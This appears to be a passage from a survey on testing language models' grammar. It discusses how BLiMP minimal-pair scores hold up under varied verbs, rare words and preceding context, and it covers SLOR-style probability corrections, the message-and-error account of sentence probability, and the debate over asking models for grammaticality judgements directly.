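A BLiMP score comes from particular words in particular templates, with each sentence scored on its own. A model that has learned a rule of grammar should still follow it with other words, after other text and in other kinds of sentence. Several researchers have tested this by making such changes and scoring models again. When the score falls, the model may lack a general rule, or the new test may be measuring something besides grammar.

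### More verbs

Tests of subject-verb agreement usually rely on a few verbs that the researchers picked. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that such a test mixes two questions. One is whether a model can choose the right form of any verb, and the other is whether the verbs it would actually produce come out right. In their toy example, only two verbs can follow "The keys to the cabinet". The individual probabilities below are invented:

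| Verb | Right form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

There are three ways to score this model:

- A test with "be" as its only verb gives it 100%.
- Counting both verbs equally gives it 50%, because "exists" beats "exist".
- Adding up the probability of the right forms gives 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the model would produce a right form 70% of the time.

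Newman and colleagues compiled a list of 3,562 verbs and kept, for each model, those whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. That left between 980 and 1,265 verbs. They tried them in Marvin and Linzen's templates and in BLiMP's (all figures are percentages):

| Sentences | BERT: few verbs | BERT: many verbs | BERT: likely output | GPT-2: few verbs | GPT-2: many verbs | GPT-2: likely output |
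|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Verb after a phrase like "to the cabinet" | 93 | 83 | 91 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Verb in a clause inside another sentence | 89 | 67 | 92 | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| BLiMP | 90 | 73 | 81 | 91 | 75 | 82 |

The usual tests include only a few verbs, which made both models look more consistent than they were. Most of the errors came from verbs to which the model gave a low probability in that position. In one construction, BERT was correct for over 94% of verbs in the top 90% of its probability mass, but for under 80% of those in the bottom 0.001%.

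The hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gave "like" a higher probability than the correct "likes", so it got one of the three verbs in the test wrong. But its most probable word was "meets", at 0.20, compared with 0.048 for "meet".

Part of GPT-2's drop comes from the test itself. GPT-2 uses only the words before the verb, so after "The officer" it may give "experience" a high probability because the sentence could continue "The officer experience is overwhelming". BERT also uses the words after the verb, and its BLiMP score still fell by 17 points. This is fairly good evidence that how well BERT handled agreement depended on the verb, since a general rule would cover unlikely verbs too.

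### Rarer words

Recent models handle unusual words much better. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, regenerated all 67 of BLiMP's sets with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three bands of frequency. The rarest band contains words that occur between about once in 6 million words and once in 60 million, which gives pairs like "The jockeys antagonize this / these reformist". The table gives the percentage of correct pairs for models without instruction tuning:

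| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

The rare words made the sentences much less probable, but they affected both sentences in a pair. The models did not depend much on having seen the words together. In the very rare band, 86% of the word combinations that White and Arase checked, such as a verb with its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9% in the original BLiMP.

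The averages hide some large changes in individual sets. These are means over six models:

| Contrast | Example with very rare words | Correct with common words | Change with very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Splicers weren't readjusted / *flounced | 79.9% | −14.1 |
| Reflexive and its subject | Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself / *A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself | 65.3% | −9.9 |
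| Gender of a reflexive | none given | 97.4% | −7.5 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | none given | 65.5% | +9.1 |

Failures on sentences with rare words have more to do with vocabulary than with grammar. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a reader has to know that "flounce" doesn't take an object. A model could have a perfect rule for passives and still fail here because it has learned too little about the verb. People have the same difficulty. White and Arase showed three native speakers pairs from eight sets on which the models' performance had declined. From common to very rare words, the share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 16% to 33%, and the accuracy of the other answers fell from 98% to 88%.

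The improvement in agreement also fits this reading. Many common words can be either a noun or a verb, like "experience" in the sentence about the officer, and common nouns near the verb can be strong attractors. Using rare words removes some of these ambiguities and attractors. FreqBLiMP differs from Newman and colleagues' test because its words are rare in general rather than unlikely in one position. Still, the models did not do worse, as they should have if their agreement depended on familiar verbs.

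Instruction tuning lowered one model's score far more than rare words did. Gemma-4-31B averaged 77.4% across the three bands before tuning and 58.9% after. Qwen2.5-72B lost 1.4 points and Llama-3.1-70B gained 1.1. White and Arase suggest that the probability a tuned model assigns to a bare sentence may reflect its training for dialogue. Tuning is unlikely to have removed that much of Gemma's knowledge of grammar, so the scoring method is the more likely cause of the drop.

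### Text before the pair

Language models learn from long stretches of text, while BLiMP gives them one short sentence at a time. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, put the same text in front of both sentences of a pair and measured how accuracy changed. They tested a small GPT-2 and five models from OPT, a family released by Meta, with up to about 1,000 tokens of added text. On BLiMP, the largest changes were roughly these:

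| Added text | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Acceptable sentences from the same BLiMP set | up by 15 or more |
| Acceptable sentences from other sets | up by 5 at most |
| Unacceptable sentences from the same set | down by 50 to 80 |
| Unacceptable sentences from other sets | down by 20 at most |
| Wikipedia | no significant change |

The models ranked the pairs about equally well with or without Wikipedia text in front of them, however long that text was, which is reassuring for anyone who uses BLiMP scores.

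The drop of 50 to 80 points isn't a sign of missing grammar, because a model that starts near 80% and loses 60 points is choosing the wrong sentence four times out of five, far more often than it would by guessing. After enough sentences with the same error, the model assigns a higher probability to another sentence with that error, which requires detecting what those sentences have in common. The largest OPT model lost the most, as one would expect if larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context.

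The sentences could still share only superficial features. BLiMP's templates are so regular that a model might only be copying the position of certain words. To test this, Sinha and colleagues altered the added sentences without changing the construction, for instance by starting them with "First and foremost" or putting them inside a quotation. These changes weakened the effect only slightly, though larger additions weakened it more. Shared words and simple grammatical relations didn't explain the effect either. These results are evidence against the crudest kind of copying, but they don't prove that the models use the linguist's rule, because a cue such as "these sentences contain *ever*" would still hold after all of these alterations.

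The researchers also found broadly similar effects with pairs of more and less stereotypical sentences, so the tendency to favor sentences like those already in the context extends beyond grammar. A tester should score each pair separately, because if several pairs from one set share a context, the earlier sentences can change the result for the later ones.

Two more recent studies suggest that context still matters, though neither repeats this experiment. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) reports that the structure of a preceding sentence affects how models complete the next one. After a sentence like "She gave the boy a book", models produce more sentences of that form, and the same goes for "She gave a book to the boy". *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment* (Kardinata, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) found that telling large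 models where a sentence would be used can change the acceptability ratings they give it. How much the ratings change depends on the model and the subject area.

People's judgements also depend on context. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment by Lau and colleagues in which ratings moved closer together when people read the sentences as part of a text. So it would be unreasonable to expect a model's preferences to stay exactly the same in every context.

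### Simple rules that pass template tests

Changing the words and the context leaves the templates in place. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) argue that the templates are too uniform to show whether a model has learned grammar. Four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement put the verb right after its subject. The other two put another noun in between, but the subject is still the first noun. A model could therefore get every pair in all six sets right by making the verb agree with the first noun, a rule that would fail on "According to the sisters, Cheryl bakes".

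Simple rules that refer only to things like the position of a word or its last letter scored 84.35% on BLiMP and 93.97% on Zorro, a similar collection with vocabulary that young children know. Each set of pairs had its own rule. For example, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives the right answer for every pair in one Zorro set on islands. The BLiMP score is higher than GPT-2's 81.5% in 2020 and not far below the 88.6% for people.

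This doesn't mean that GPT-2 uses such rules. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote their rules knowing which sentences were right, whereas a pretrained model has no labels from which to learn that the third-last word matters. But the result shows that a high score on a single set doesn't rule out simple explanations, much as a model could pass half of the filler-gap sets through a general preference for "that".

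A second comparison used baselines that learned from text. BabyBERTa is a small masked model trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same text, one on the words and one on their parts of speech:

| | Zorro, average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91% |
| 5-gram on words | 63.44% |
| 5-gram on parts of speech | 57.59% |
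| Either 5-gram right | 83.43% |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and 23 of BLiMP's 67, which is a problem for using those sets as evidence of grammar. The score in the last row of the table is inflated because it counts a pair as correct if either model gets it right. Two models guessing at random would score 75% under that rule. If these two models made unrelated errors, they would score about 84%, almost exactly the figure in the table.

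### Pairs from linguistics publications

As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger, a test set built from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. It covers 519 types of sentence, with eight examples of each, all written by hand to make sense. At least 40 people gave numerical ratings for each type. One pair is "It seems that Melissa is happy" and "Melissa seems that is happy".

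On 2,391 pairs from this set, all the models were further behind people than on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models once its scores were corrected for word frequency and sentence length. It also came close to a RoBERTa trained on 10 million words. But the trigram model was trained on 100 million words of British English, far more than BabyBERTa, so the comparison isn't equal.

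They also measured how much the scores vary among the eight sentences of one type, which share a structure but use different words. The standard deviation averaged 0.288 for human ratings and 0.451 to 0.554 for the neural models' scores. If a model's scores depended only on structure, they should hardly vary within a type. But sentence probability always depends on the words, and averaging over dozens of people smooths out the human ratings. The trigram's raw log probabilities varied by only 0.331, closer to the human figure than any neural model's scores, but this doesn't show that the trigram knows more grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also warn against reading too much into one good result.

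*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* replies that studies like this one risk underestimating models, because many of the pairs are only loosely matched. If the two sentences express different things, one may be more probable because its message is more common. An extreme case pairs "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck…" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", and a model's preference between those two is weak evidence of what it knows about grammar.

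The reply is right about such pairs, but it isn't clear how many of them LI-Adger contains. The collection with the apples and the submarine combines two sets of examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, and LI-Adger draws on only one of them, whose creators matched the words within each pair. The reply also doesn't answer the criticism of the template tests, because uniform templates can make a model's score too high on those tests even if loose matching makes it too low on another. And loose pairs should lower the trigram model's score too, so they don't explain why it did about as well as BabyBERTa.

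### Requiring the right size of difference

Pair tests usually ignore how strongly a model prefers one sentence. Vázquez Martínez (2021), in *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, proposes that the model's preference should also be about as strong as people's. The steps are:

1. Convert the human ratings and the model's scores to the same scale, by subtracting the mean over all sentences and dividing by the standard deviation.
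2. For each pair, subtract the unacceptable sentence's value from the acceptable one's. This gives a human gap, Δh, and a model gap, Δm.
3. Count the pair as correct only if both gaps have the same sign and |Δh − Δm| < δ, where δ is the largest mismatch allowed.

Here are two pairs from LI-Adger, with gaps from the trigram model's log probabilities:

| Pair | Human gap | Model gap | Mismatch | Result with δ = 1 |
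|---|---|---|---|---|
| John tried to win / *John tried himself to win | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.69 | Fails: gap too small |
| Sarah counted the change accurately / *Sarah accurately counted the change | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.18 | Fails: wrong sign |

In an ordinary test, the model would pass on the first pair because it ranks the sentences correctly. In the second pair, people see almost no difference between the sentences, though the linguist marked one as ungrammatical. The model fails on this pair because it gives the marked sentence a slightly higher score.

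The abstract reports that BERT's accuracy falls from 94% to 38%, but those figures belong to two different models. On 2,365 pairs, the percentages are:

| Model | Right order | δ = 1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, cased, fine-tuned on CoLA | 93.6 | 56.1 | 30.7 |
| BERT-large, cased, not fine-tuned | 87.1 | 66.1 | 37.6 |
| BERT-large, uncased, not fine-tuned | 86.6 | 65.8 | 37.8 |
| Trigram, corrected for frequency and length | 75.3 | 52.0 | 30.1 |

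Fine-tuning on CoLA improved BERT's ranking of the pairs but made the gaps between its scores less accurate. CoLA's labels are yes or no, and the fine-tuned model's scores cluster around two values, about 0.73 and −1.40, which removes most of the information about degree. Its gap for a pair is therefore usually close to either 0 or 2.1. When people judge the difference to be a moderate 1, both values are off by more than 0.5.

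Asking for the right degree is reasonable in principle, since people find some errors much worse than others, but the criterion is a harsh test of it. A model whose gaps were always exactly 60% of the human ones would rank the errors exactly as people do, yet it would fail on "John tried himself to win" with δ = 0.5, because its gap would be 1.39 instead of 2.32.

Something similar probably happens with sentence probabilities. Long sentences and rare words spread a model's scores widely, so the difference that grammar makes within a pair looks small relative to that spread. Correcting the trigram's scores for frequency and length raised its result at δ = 0.5 from 16.5% to 30.1% without changing what it had learned. Vázquez Martínez didn't apply this correction to BERT.

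A correlation avoids the problem of scale. The gaps of the BERT models without fine-tuning correlated with the human gaps at 0.38 to 0.39, still a modest level. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* also reports a positive correlation for GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, after removing the most loosely matched pairs. The correlation was generally stronger for pairs with closer meanings in English, but not in Chinese. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 for BERT and XLNet, another early Transformer, with ratings of whole sentences from other experiments. These aren't directly comparable with the correlations between gaps, partly because a gap combines the noise of two ratings.

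The biggest omission is a human score to compare with BERT's 38%. That result would be a serious failure if the gaps from one half of the raters matched those from the other half within 0.5 on nearly every pair, but much less alarming if they matched on only 60%. *BLiMP-RO* reports that two newer collections, BLiMP-NL for Dutch and TurBLiMP for Turkish, include graded human ratings, so researchers could run the same check there.

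## When sentence probability reveals grammaticality

In 1957 Chomsky argued that a sentence's probability and its grammaticality are different things. His best-known evidence is a pair of sentences made of the same five words, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both were extremely improbable because people had little reason to say either one, yet English speakers hear only the first as grammatical. He also predicted that ranking all word sequences of a given length by their statistical resemblance to English would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones mixed throughout the list.

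If he was right, it isn't obvious that probabilities can show what a model knows about grammar. The usual defence of tests like BLiMP is that a well-matched pair controls for everything except the grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, by Jennifer Hu and four colleagues, formalises this defence mathematically and shows where it fails.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues imagine that a speaker starts with a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

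P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(m) × P(g given m) × P(s given m and g)

Here m is a message, and g records whether the speaker expresses it grammatically. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume each message has exactly one correct sentence. English often has two, as in "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", so they count the choice of wording as part of the message.

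The rest of the derivation goes like this:

1. Let ε be the small probability that the speaker makes an error, and K the number of different errors available. A particular error then has a probability of about ε/K.
2. A good sentence comes about mainly when the speaker has its message and makes no error. That has a probability of (1 − ε) × P(m), which is close to P(m).
3. A bad sentence comes about only through an error. Its likeliest sources are messages whose correct sentences are one error away. If P(neighbours) is the total probability of those messages, the bad sentence has a probability of about (ε/K) × P(neighbours).
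4. Let A stand for P(neighbours) / (K × P(m)), where m is the message of the good sentence in the pair.

Taking logarithms gives:

log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The message appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference depends only on ε and A, and the good sentence is more probable whenever ε × A is less than 1.

In the invented example below, the speaker makes an error 1% of the time and has 10 errors to choose from. The only neighbour of each bad sentence is the good sentence beside it, so an error divides the probability by 1,000.

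| Sentence | Probability of the message | Probability of the sentence | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | −13.82 |
| *The cat sleep | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | −20.72 |
| The yak sleeps | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.03 |
| *The yak sleep | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | −29.93 |

Each grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its ungrammatical partner. But "The cat sleep" is ten times as probable as "The yak sleeps", because people talk about cats much more than about yaks. This speaker would therefore score 100% on a minimal-pair test, even though any single probability cut-off would misclassify at least one of the four sentences.

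Chomsky's two sentences fit the same scheme. The second is the first in reverse, which takes two swaps of words. If each swap counts as one error with the same cost as above, the jumble is a million times less probable than the original. Both are rare, but the first is rare only because of its odd message. (It is no longer a fair test for a language model, which has probably met it many times in discussions of Chomsky.)

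The scheme also helps explain a puzzle that Hu and colleagues raise. Language models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet they give many ungrammatical ones a higher probability than some grammatical ones. In the example, errors make up only 1% of everything the speaker says, but a particular error about a cat can still be more common than a particular correct sentence about a yak.

### "The moons emerge"

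The paper's own example uses the eight sentences formed from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives these three a higher average probability than the other five, but it gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

People on Earth rarely mention several moons emerging. "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moons emerge", but it is also one error away from "The moon emerges", whose message is far more common, so A is large. Suppose that people talk about one moon emerging 10,000 times as often as about several. At the error rate in the table, "The moon emerge" would be about ten times as probable as "The moons emerge", even if the model had learned agreement perfectly.

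By the paper's definition, the bad sentence in a minimal pair must very probably be a failed attempt to express the good sentence's message. One of the seven minimal pairs in the paper's example is "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", but "The moon emerge" is more likely to be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges". The definition is evidently hard to apply even to three-word sentences.

In pairs for testing agreement, there is often a risk that the ungrammatical sentence will be more probable than the grammatical one. "The cats eats mice" differs by one word from both "The cat eats mice" and "The cats eat mice". It should nearly always be less probable than whichever has the more common message, but it could be more probable than the other if that message is rare enough. A researcher could guard against this by comparing the ungrammatical sentence with both grammatical ones.

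Pairs are more likely to mislead when their sentences are less closely matched. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but "he" is far more common than "Cordelia", so a model that assigns the second a higher probability may still have learned that "herself" must agree with its subject. The pairs that began with "No students" and "Most students", on which an LSTM did worse than guessing in 2018, probably had the same problem.

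### Testing the predictions

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. They use GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a smaller model of each kind for Chinese.

| Prediction | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The log probabilities of the good and bad sentences rise and fall together from pair to pair, less so when the meanings differ | About 202,000 English and 75,000 Chinese pairs | Largely confirmed in both languages |
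| The gap between the two log probabilities goes with the gap in people's ratings, less so when the meanings differ | 1,883 English and 213 Chinese pairs | First part confirmed in both languages, second part only in English |
| Probability separates unpaired good and bad sentences poorly | English sentences from five collections, including BLiMP and CoLA | Confirmed |

Messages can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated how close two messages are by using a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measuring the distance between the two lists. They sorted the pairs by distance into ten groups of equal size.

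The first result rules out the idea that grammaticality alone determines a sentence's probability, since all ungrammatical sentences would then have about the same probability. It is weak evidence for anything more specific, because the sentences in a pair share most of their words, and even a program that only counted how common each word is would give them similar probabilities.

The second prediction is more demanding. It assumes that people's ratings depend on how plausible the message is and on how costly the errors are:

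acceptability ≈ w₁ × log P(m) + w₂ × (log cost of the errors)

The two weights, w₁ and w₂, represent how much each part matters to people. When two sentences have the same message, the message cancels out of the difference between their ratings, as it does with probabilities. Only the effect of the errors remains, so the difference in human ratings should correlate with the difference in the model's probabilities.

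The relationship appeared in both languages, but the Chinese data gave no clear sign that it weakens as the meanings move apart. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may vary less in distance, that the model used to measure their meanings may be worse, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect slightly different things. A simpler explanation is possibly that there were too few pairs. Dividing 213 pairs into ten groups leaves at most about 21 in each, and a correlation from 21 pairs can easily be off by 0.2. So the Chinese result doesn't support the second part of the prediction, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

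To test the third prediction, the researchers pooled the sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. This frequency, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the table about cats and yaks, there are four ways to pick one good and one bad sentence. The good sentence scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

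According to the theory, the AUC depends on how widely the messages vary in probability. Suppose that an error always lowers the log probability by 6.91, as in the table, and that the messages' log probabilities are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 3, a random grammatical sentence is more probable than a random ungrammatical one about 95% of the time. If it is 10, that falls to about 69%. The speaker's grammar is the same in both cases, and every grammatical sentence is still more probable than its ungrammatical partner.

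In the actual test, the AUC was at most 0.75 across both models and all five scoring methods, while the models ranked about 80% of the standard pairs correctly. These figures are closer than "poor separation" suggests, because both measure how often a grammatical sentence outscores an ungrammatical one, with random pairing for the AUC and matched pairing for the pair test. But 0.75 is an upper limit, and the two best scoring methods both correct for sentence length. The test sentences also differ, since the pooled set includes sentences from CoLA and the pairs do not.

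### Correcting for length and word frequency

Some of the variation in sentence probability comes from the number of words and how common they are. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, tried several corrections for both. Their example is "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable although "yak" is a much rarer word. One of the best corrections was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein had proposed for another purpose:

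SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log U(s)) / (number of words in s)

U(s) is the probability the sentence would have if each word appeared independently, at its usual rate in text. Subtracting log U(s) compensates for rare words, and dividing by the number of words keeps sentences from scoring low just because they are long. Hu and colleagues point out that SLOR measures how much more probable each word is given the preceding words than in text generally, averaged over the sentence on a log scale.

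Here is the correction applied to the invented example, assuming that "sleep" and "sleeps" are equally common:

| Sentence | log P | log U | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | −13.82 | −23.00 | 3.06 |
| *The cat sleep | −20.72 | −23.00 | 0.76 |
| The yak sleeps | −23.03 | −30.00 | 2.32 |
| *The yak sleep | −29.93 | −30.00 | 0.02 |

Now a cut-off anywhere between 0.76 and 2.32 sorts all four sentences correctly. SLOR succeeds here because "yak" is a rare word. It would help much less with a sentence whose words are common but whose message is strange, such as the one about colourless green ideas.

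Lau and colleagues tested SLOR on ordinary sentences that they had machine-translated into another language, such as Norwegian or Japanese, and back. The translation introduced many kinds of errors. Paid crowdworkers then rated the resulting sentences. The table gives the correlations between the average ratings and the scores from a recurrent neural network, which was the best unsupervised model in the study. The last column gives two estimates of how well one person's ratings matched the average of the others.

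| Source of the sentences | Log probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 to 0.73 |

These are large improvements from a simple formula with no training on ratings. But bad machine translation damages word choice and meaning as well as grammar, so the correlations reflect how natural a sentence sounds overall. Lau and colleagues conclude that people's knowledge of grammar could be probabilistic. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a yes-or-no grammar combined with a theory of how people process sentences.

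SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, let it vary:

score(s) = (log P(s) − β × log U(s) + γ) / (number of tokens in s)

They call this formula MORCELA. The number β sets how strongly to correct for word frequency, and γ adjusts the correction for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR. They fitted both numbers separately for each model, using people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Some results for Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text:

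| Parameters | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.89 | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| 160 million | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 0.70 | 11.6 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.65 | 11.6 | 0.66 |

For the largest Pythia models, the correlation was up to 0.17 higher than with SLOR and up to 0.33 higher than with plain log probability. It was still well below the 0.86 correlation between the ratings of two random halves of the raters.

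Every β was below 1, so SLOR corrects too much for rare words, especially in large models. Tjuatja and colleagues traced this to how well models predict rare words from context. For example, a chemical's name is rare in general but not in an article about chemistry, and larger models are better at using the rest of the article to predict it. The better a model predicts a rare word, the less correction it needs for the word's rarity.

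Every γ was positive, so dividing by length favours long sentences too much. The length adjustment alone accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in squared error for the largest Pythia model. Part of this gain may be unrelated to the model's probabilities, because γ lets length affect the score directly and so would also reflect any preference the raters had for short sentences.

Because the formula is fitted to ratings, it isn't strictly a zero-shot method. But it has only two more adjustable numbers than SLOR, so fitting it can't teach a model any grammar. The other option is to control the words when writing the test, as White and Arase did by building pairs from words of similar frequency. SLOR makes little difference for such pairs, because log U(s) and the length are almost the same for both sentences.

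### The demand for a threshold

*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objects to testing models with minimal pairs. It responds to an earlier paper by Hu and others, in a dispute about whether to ask models for judgements in words. The reply argues that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from them. If a model's probabilities reflected a real grasp of grammar, on this argument, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

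To test this, Leivada and colleagues searched for the threshold that would classify the most sentences correctly. The best one was right for only 60% of sentences with one OpenAI model and 58% with another. They repeated the analysis with 13 open models, on BLiMP's sentences as well as their own, and accuracy was between 55% and 61%.

No threshold on plain probability could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across a whole language. As Lau and colleagues point out, the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can each have a probability of 0.01 or more. In general, for any small number ε, at most 1/ε sentences can each have a probability of ε or more. English has no longest sentence and therefore has infinitely many grammatical ones, so nearly all of them must fall below any threshold we choose.

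This would be true of a system with perfect grammar, as long as it assigned probabilities to sentences. The proof doesn't explain the 60%, however, because a test set contains a limited number of short sentences, and a threshold could in principle separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. The message-and-error account explains it, because a model that predicts text well must give common messages a high probability, even when they contain errors, and rare messages a low probability.

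Hu and colleagues also reply that a fair test has to suit the system being tested. A language model is trained only to predict text, so it seems unreasonable to expect the probability it assigns to a string to behave like a grammaticality judgment.

I find it more useful to separate two claims here.

The failure of a probability threshold to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is poor evidence that a model lacks grammar, because a threshold would also fail for a model with perfect grammar. But the objection is correct that success on minimal pairs doesn't show that models judge sentences as people do. People can't be relying only on a sentence's probability when they judge it on its own.

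The probe that Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained on damaged sentences beat sentence probability on CoLA. The model therefore contains some of the information needed to judge single sentences, even though its probabilities obscure it.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella suggest that models may instead succeed on pairs simply because they see well-formed sentences more often in training. Exposure to the exact sentences can't explain this success, because models did almost as well when White and Arase used very rare words, which the models can seldom have seen together. If the explanation is that models have picked up the patterns of well-formed sentences, it is hard to distinguish from learning grammar.

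### Assumptions behind the reply

The message cancels out only under certain conditions, and some of them are doubtful:

| Assumption | A case where it may fail |
|---|---|
| Errors are about equally rare for all messages | People make more agreement errors after an attractor, as in "The keys to the cabinet is" |
| No far more common message lies one error away | "The moon emerge" |
| Each bad sentence has an obvious intended message | "Some glaciers are scaring" |
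| The model's probabilities are close to those of real text | A small or poorly trained model |

A model that predicted human writing perfectly would also predict its mistakes, so it would give "The keys to the cabinet is" a higher probability than a rarer kind of error. A small gap in probability between the good and bad sentences could then reflect how often people make the mistake, rather than the model's uncertainty about the rule. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can vary, for instance when clauses are nested several deep, but assume that they vary much less than the probabilities of messages.

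The last assumption matters most. The equations describe how people produce text, and they apply to a language model only if it has learned to imitate that text well. Hu and colleagues consider this reasonable for the models they tested. But it takes for granted that a model has learned the difference between a rare message and an error, which is what a grammar test is supposed to measure.

Two of the three predictions can't show whether a model has learned grammar, because a 5-gram model would probably also give similar scores to the sentences in a pair and do badly at separating unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Better evidence is that the model scores the grammatical sentence in a pair higher, and that its score differences within pairs correlate with differences in people's judgments.

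The account also makes failures easy to excuse, because a defender can always say that the two messages in a wrongly ranked pair weren't close enough. GPT-2's poor result on BLiMP's pairs like "toured / coped that art gallery" could be excused this way, since it is hard to say what someone who wrote "coped that art gallery" meant. Yet the much simpler 5-gram model ranked most of these pairs correctly, so a mismatch in meaning doesn't make them impossible to rank. To test this excuse, researchers would need to measure how close the messages are before looking at the scores, then check whether accuracy rises as the messages get closer.

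## Asking a model for its judgement in words

Leivada and colleagues' demand for a probability threshold arose from a dispute over a simpler method, asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical. This method needs no training on labels and, like a classifier, judges one sentence at a time. It also seems a fair way to compare models with people, who answer the same question in experiments.

### The exchange in PNAS

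In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" between November 2022 and February 2023. Their 80 sentences covered eight phenomena, such as agreement, polarity items and adjective order, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked about every sentence ten times.

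| Model | Answered "yes" | Correct | Correct on grammatical | Correct on ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57.0% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because half of the sentences are grammatical. On the scale used for CoLA, all three models would have an MCC below 0.2. The second model came close to a program that always answers "acceptable".

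The answers were also unstable. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers about a sentence differed from the model's more common answer (the maximum is five). Counting only the more common answer for each sentence raised the share of "yes" to 85%, so the instability had partly masked the bias towards "yes". Eighty native speakers answered the same question about the same sentences, also ten times each. They were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, and became more accurate and more consistent with repetition.

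The instability is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dentella and colleagues used the default settings, which make these models pick words partly at random. A model that slightly favours "yes" will sometimes answer "no", even though the model hasn't changed.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a matched partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models ranked all or nearly all pairs correctly, except those with clauses nested inside one another, where people had been right only 47.1% of the time. The more surprising (less probable) a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for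 the two davinci models.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. For example, 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues count as ungrammatical.

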